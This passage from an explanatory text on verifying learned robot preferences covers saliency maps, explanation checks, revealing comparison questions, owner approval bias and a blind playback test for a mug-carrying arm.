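The same thing happened with the video game Seaquest, where the network predicted points mainly from the on-screen score. Removing the score display made the network's output very noisy, but an agent trained on that output lost fewer points than an agent trained on the true reward. The first agent scored 712 points with the display and 540 without it, while the second scored 1,746 and 934.

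Saliency maps mislead in this way because they mark every change in the score as important, while a robot's behaviour depends on which option scores highest. The mug robot's reward function is a weighted sum, so the saliency of each feature is its weight. Doubling all three weights doubles every feature's saliency but doesn't change which route the robot takes. If the other weights are 1 and 3, raising the laptop weight from 0.9 to 1.1 hardly changes the map, but it switches the robot from the direct route to the detour.

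Michaud and colleagues also warn that their methods aren't guaranteed to reveal a problem and so can give a false sense of security. The networks they studied learned from the true reward, with no human error, and still picked up odd rules. A network trained on an owner's choices could be worse. A verifier can use a saliency map to find things to test, such as whether the robot is reacting to the apple beside the laptop.

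Recent work on language models automates this testing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a model that explains in words why a reward function scored one answer above another. The system then adds the named quality to the lower-scoring answer, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and scores both again. An explanation counts as verified only if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. A technician could run the same test on a mug-carrying robot that uses a network to score trips. If the explanation is that the robot prefers the detour because it stays further from the laptop, moving the direct route away from the laptop in simulation should raise its score, and moving the detour closer should lower its score. This would confirm that the explanation is true of the robot, but it would not test whether the owner has the same preference.

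### Showing where the behaviour changes

Someone who watches the mug robot take the detour may conclude that it avoids laptops, avoids apples or likes long routes. Their conclusion depends on what they thought the robot might have done instead. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals* uses this dependence to choose demonstrations. Its method estimates which alternatives a person probably has in mind after the demonstrations so far, then picks the next demonstration to rule those out. It also introduces the features gradually.

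The most useful contrast for a verifier is between trips just before and just after the point where the robot's choice flips. Suppose the technician gradually clutters the table so that the detour tips the mug more and more. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the robot takes the detour as long as the detour's uprightness stays above about 0.63. With a laptop weight of 5, it takes the detour until uprightness falls to about 0.13. The technician can play one trip from each side of the switch. An owner who couldn't name a weight may still see that the robot switches far too late.

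### Questions that show what the robot believes

A robot that is still asking comparison questions can use them to show what it has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. If it chooses questions only for information gain, it may show one trip in which it carries the dishes low and stacks them, and another in which it carries them high and doesn't stack them. The answer tells the robot about height, but the person will think it hasn't learned about stacking. If the robot stacks the dishes in both trips, the person can see that only the height is unsettled.

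To choose such questions, the robot first summarises its own belief. It considers the different weights the person might have, plans the best trip for each, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of every feature across those trips. A small standard deviation means that the robot is sure about that feature. It then assumes that people expect its questions to resemble this summary:

P(question | summary) ∝ exp(−d²)

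Here d is the distance between the summary and the same figures for the trips in the question. Suppose the mug robot is sure that closeness to the table should be 0.8, so the standard deviation is 0, while its planned distance from the laptop has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A question with two trips at a closeness of 0.8 and laptop distances of 0.2 and 0.8 matches exactly, so exp(−d²) is 1. If the second trip instead has a closeness of 0.2, the mean closeness falls to 0.5 and its standard deviation rises to 0.3. Then d² is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and exp(−d²) is 0.84. Multiplying the values for three such questions gives 0.58, so the person is less likely to work out what the robot knows.

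The robot asks the question that maximises

information gain + λ × (the person's estimated belief in the true summary)

The designer sets λ. At zero, the robot ignores what the person will conclude. When λ is very large, it may ask questions from which it learns nothing. For example, it could show one trip that starts low and ends high and another that does the reverse. The person can see that the robot is unsure about height, but both trips have the same average height, so the robot can't learn from the answer. Habibian and colleagues suggest starting with a λ of 1 and assuming that people remember at least the last three questions. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain and the second term has more influence on which question it chooses, so its questions look more like the behaviour it has settled on. The researchers proved this for people whose preferences stay fixed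 and who always answer consistently.

In simulations, the robot learned at about the same speed with the combined method as when it chose questions only for information gain. Simulated people learned no more about the robot from questions chosen only for information gain than from random ones. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated people interpreted questions with the same formula that the robot used to choose them.

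The studies with real people are better evidence. In an online survey, 50 people watched videos of questions chosen to be as revealing as possible, and correctly inferred which of three preferences the robot was unsure about. Ten people then taught a real Fetch arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects, answering eight questions per task with each method. They found questions chosen both to be revealing and for information gain easier to answer, more revealing and better focused than questions chosen for information gain alone.

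The researchers then tested whether this helps people judge a robot's learning, using a second group of ten participants. In a sorting task, they secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions chosen for information gain alone, people were unsure whether it had learned any of the three preferences. With the combined questions, they correctly said it had learned which shelf to use and how far back to put the cup, but not which cup to take. In a dish-stacking task, people could stop teaching when they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six with the combined method, but with information gain alone they answered all 12 and never declared it ready.

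These groups are small, and the robot that couldn't learn about the cup was also visibly unsure about it. A robot that is confidently wrong is harder to catch. The robot in the television example is sure that mugs belong near the table, so both trips in a revealing question would keep the mug low, even at breakfast. An owner who has to pick one trip can't object to the height. The technician should let the owner answer "neither" and occasionally ask whether both trips got something wrong.

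This approach is harder to use with newer robots. Habibian and colleagues used features that people can recognise, such as height. In Dennler and colleagues' study, a neural network computed the numbers that described each behaviour, and such numbers may not correspond to anything a person could name.

### Approving whatever is presented

At the end of Habibian and colleagues' first study on the Fetch arm, participants watched a playback of the robot's final behaviour and rated how well it matched what they had wanted. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods. The robot may have learned well with both. But participants also knew that the behaviour came from their own answers, which could have inclined them to approve of it. The choice blindness experiments show that people will often defend even a choice they never made.

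An owner's approval is weak evidence if they would also have approved of something else. Suppose an owner says yes to the right behaviour 95% of the time and to a wrong one 80% of the time. A yes then multiplies the odds that the robot is right by only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. To measure the 80% figure directly, the technician would have to present a wrong behaviour as the learned one, which would deceive the owner. It is better to show the owner both behaviours without saying which one the robot learned, and let them choose.

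*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a text-based assistant that offers help without being asked. For each of ten everyday scenarios, 34 people chose between a reply from a personalised assistant and one from a non-personalised assistant, shown in random order. They chose the personalised reply 62% of the time.

The 62% figure suggests that the personalised assistant's replies were somewhat better for people in general. The researchers had fitted these replies to invented users, so no participant was choosing a reply fitted to themselves. The researchers also asked which reply "feels more appropriate", not which one was personalised. Participants' reasons fit this reading, since they often rejected suggestions that came too early, too late or in the middle of something else. Xuan and colleagues treat the figure as descriptive.

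The same people then had ten interactions with an assistant that adapted to their feedback, one that never changed, or one that alternated. To avoid raising expectations, the researchers told them only that they were comparing "pre-configured assistant personalities". The adaptive assistant got higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction, and several people who used the alternating one could tell which sessions had used their feedback. The groups were too small for firm conclusions. At most, the study shows that people can notice when a system responds to them, which it can do while learning the wrong thing.

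### A blind playback

A blind test for one owner needs to separate what the robot has learned about that person from what almost anyone would like. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' behaviour, describes RoboArena, which ranks robot control systems by people's choices in double-blind comparisons. The procedure below adapts this approach to a single household. It is an illustration, not a published protocol.

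1. The technician prepares three sets of weights: the learned ones, those of an average owner, and a deliberately altered copy of the learned ones, for example with the laptop weight cut to a quarter.
2. The technician finds five table layouts on which the three sets produce clearly different trips, all of them safe.
3. For each layout, a computer picks a random order and the arm performs the three trips. Neither the owner nor the person running the session knows which is which.
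4. The owner picks the trip they would most like the robot to make. Nobody asks which one is "theirs".

The robot passes if the owner picks the learned trip at least four times out of five. If all three trips appeal to the owner equally, the chance of a pass is

5 × (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁵ = 11/243, or about 4.5%.

That figure holds only if the owner might plausibly choose any of the three trips. If the owner always rejects the altered trip because it is so bad, and chooses at random between the other two, the chance of a pass rises to about 19%. Requiring five out of five brings it down to 3%. The technician should therefore alter the weights enough for the owner to see a difference, but not so much that the trip looks absurd.

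A pass is evidence that the owner prefers the learned behaviour to these two alternatives on layouts like these. A pass is also evidence that the robot has learned something specific to this owner, because one of the alternatives suits the average owner. But there may be a fourth trip that the owner would like more. If the whine of the motor bothers them, the test won't reveal it, because the motor whines on all three trips.

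A failure is harder to interpret. It can be bad luck, since the test will pass only 53% of the time for an owner who picks the learned trip 70% of the time. The owner may also be unable to see the differences between trips. To check this, the technician can play pairs of trips afterwards, some of them identical, and ask whether the two trips in each pair are the same.

| What the owner picks | Likely explanation | What to do next |
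|---|---|---|
| Mostly the average owner's trip | The robot's model of this owner is wrong | Ask more comparison questions and recheck the correction log |
| Mostly the altered trip | The weight that the technician changed was wrong | Try several other values of that weight |
| A mixture, and the owner can tell the trips apart | The owner is indifferent, or dislikes something about all three | Ask whether any of the trips would be unacceptable |
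| A mixture, and the owner can't tell them apart | The differences are too small to notice | Repeat with trips that differ more |

Michaud and colleagues point out that when a robot behaves badly, its behaviour alone often doesn't show whether it learned the wrong reward function or failed to act on the right one. The technician should therefore check that the arm made the trip that scores highest under the learned weights before concluding that the weights are wrong.

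### When an explanation is still worth having

An owner who can't confirm an unspoken preference may still be able to tell that the robot inferred it for the wrong reason. Suppose the robot keeps carrying mugs low, and a technician shows the owner the pushes on its arm that taught it to do so. All of them happened in the evening, with the television on. The owner may never have thought about mug height, but can see that the pushes were meant to move the arm out of the way of the screen.

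*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a way to find such evidence for language models. When a model gives an unsatisfactory answer, the method looks for the training comparisons that contributed to the answer's high score. A robot that keeps its correction log could likewise look for the pushes that contributed to a trip the owner dislikes. The technician could then remove the misleading pushes, retrain the robot and see whether the trip changes.

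Owners may also want to contest a correct inference. A robot that has learned to set mugs down far from the edge may in effect have recorded that its owner has a tremor. The owner can't ask for that record to be deleted, or kept from visitors, without knowing it exists.

Explanations also help find forbidden behaviour, because people can usually state their prohibitions. The owner can read a list of the objects the robot avoids and notice that it includes the laptop but not the baby's cot. Five playbacks on a table would probably never show the arm passing over the cot. If the list includes the cot, the technician still needs to put an empty cot in the robot's way in simulation, because some other feature may outweigh the robot's tendency to avoid it.

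Like the other test choices, the blind choices should come before any of these explanations.
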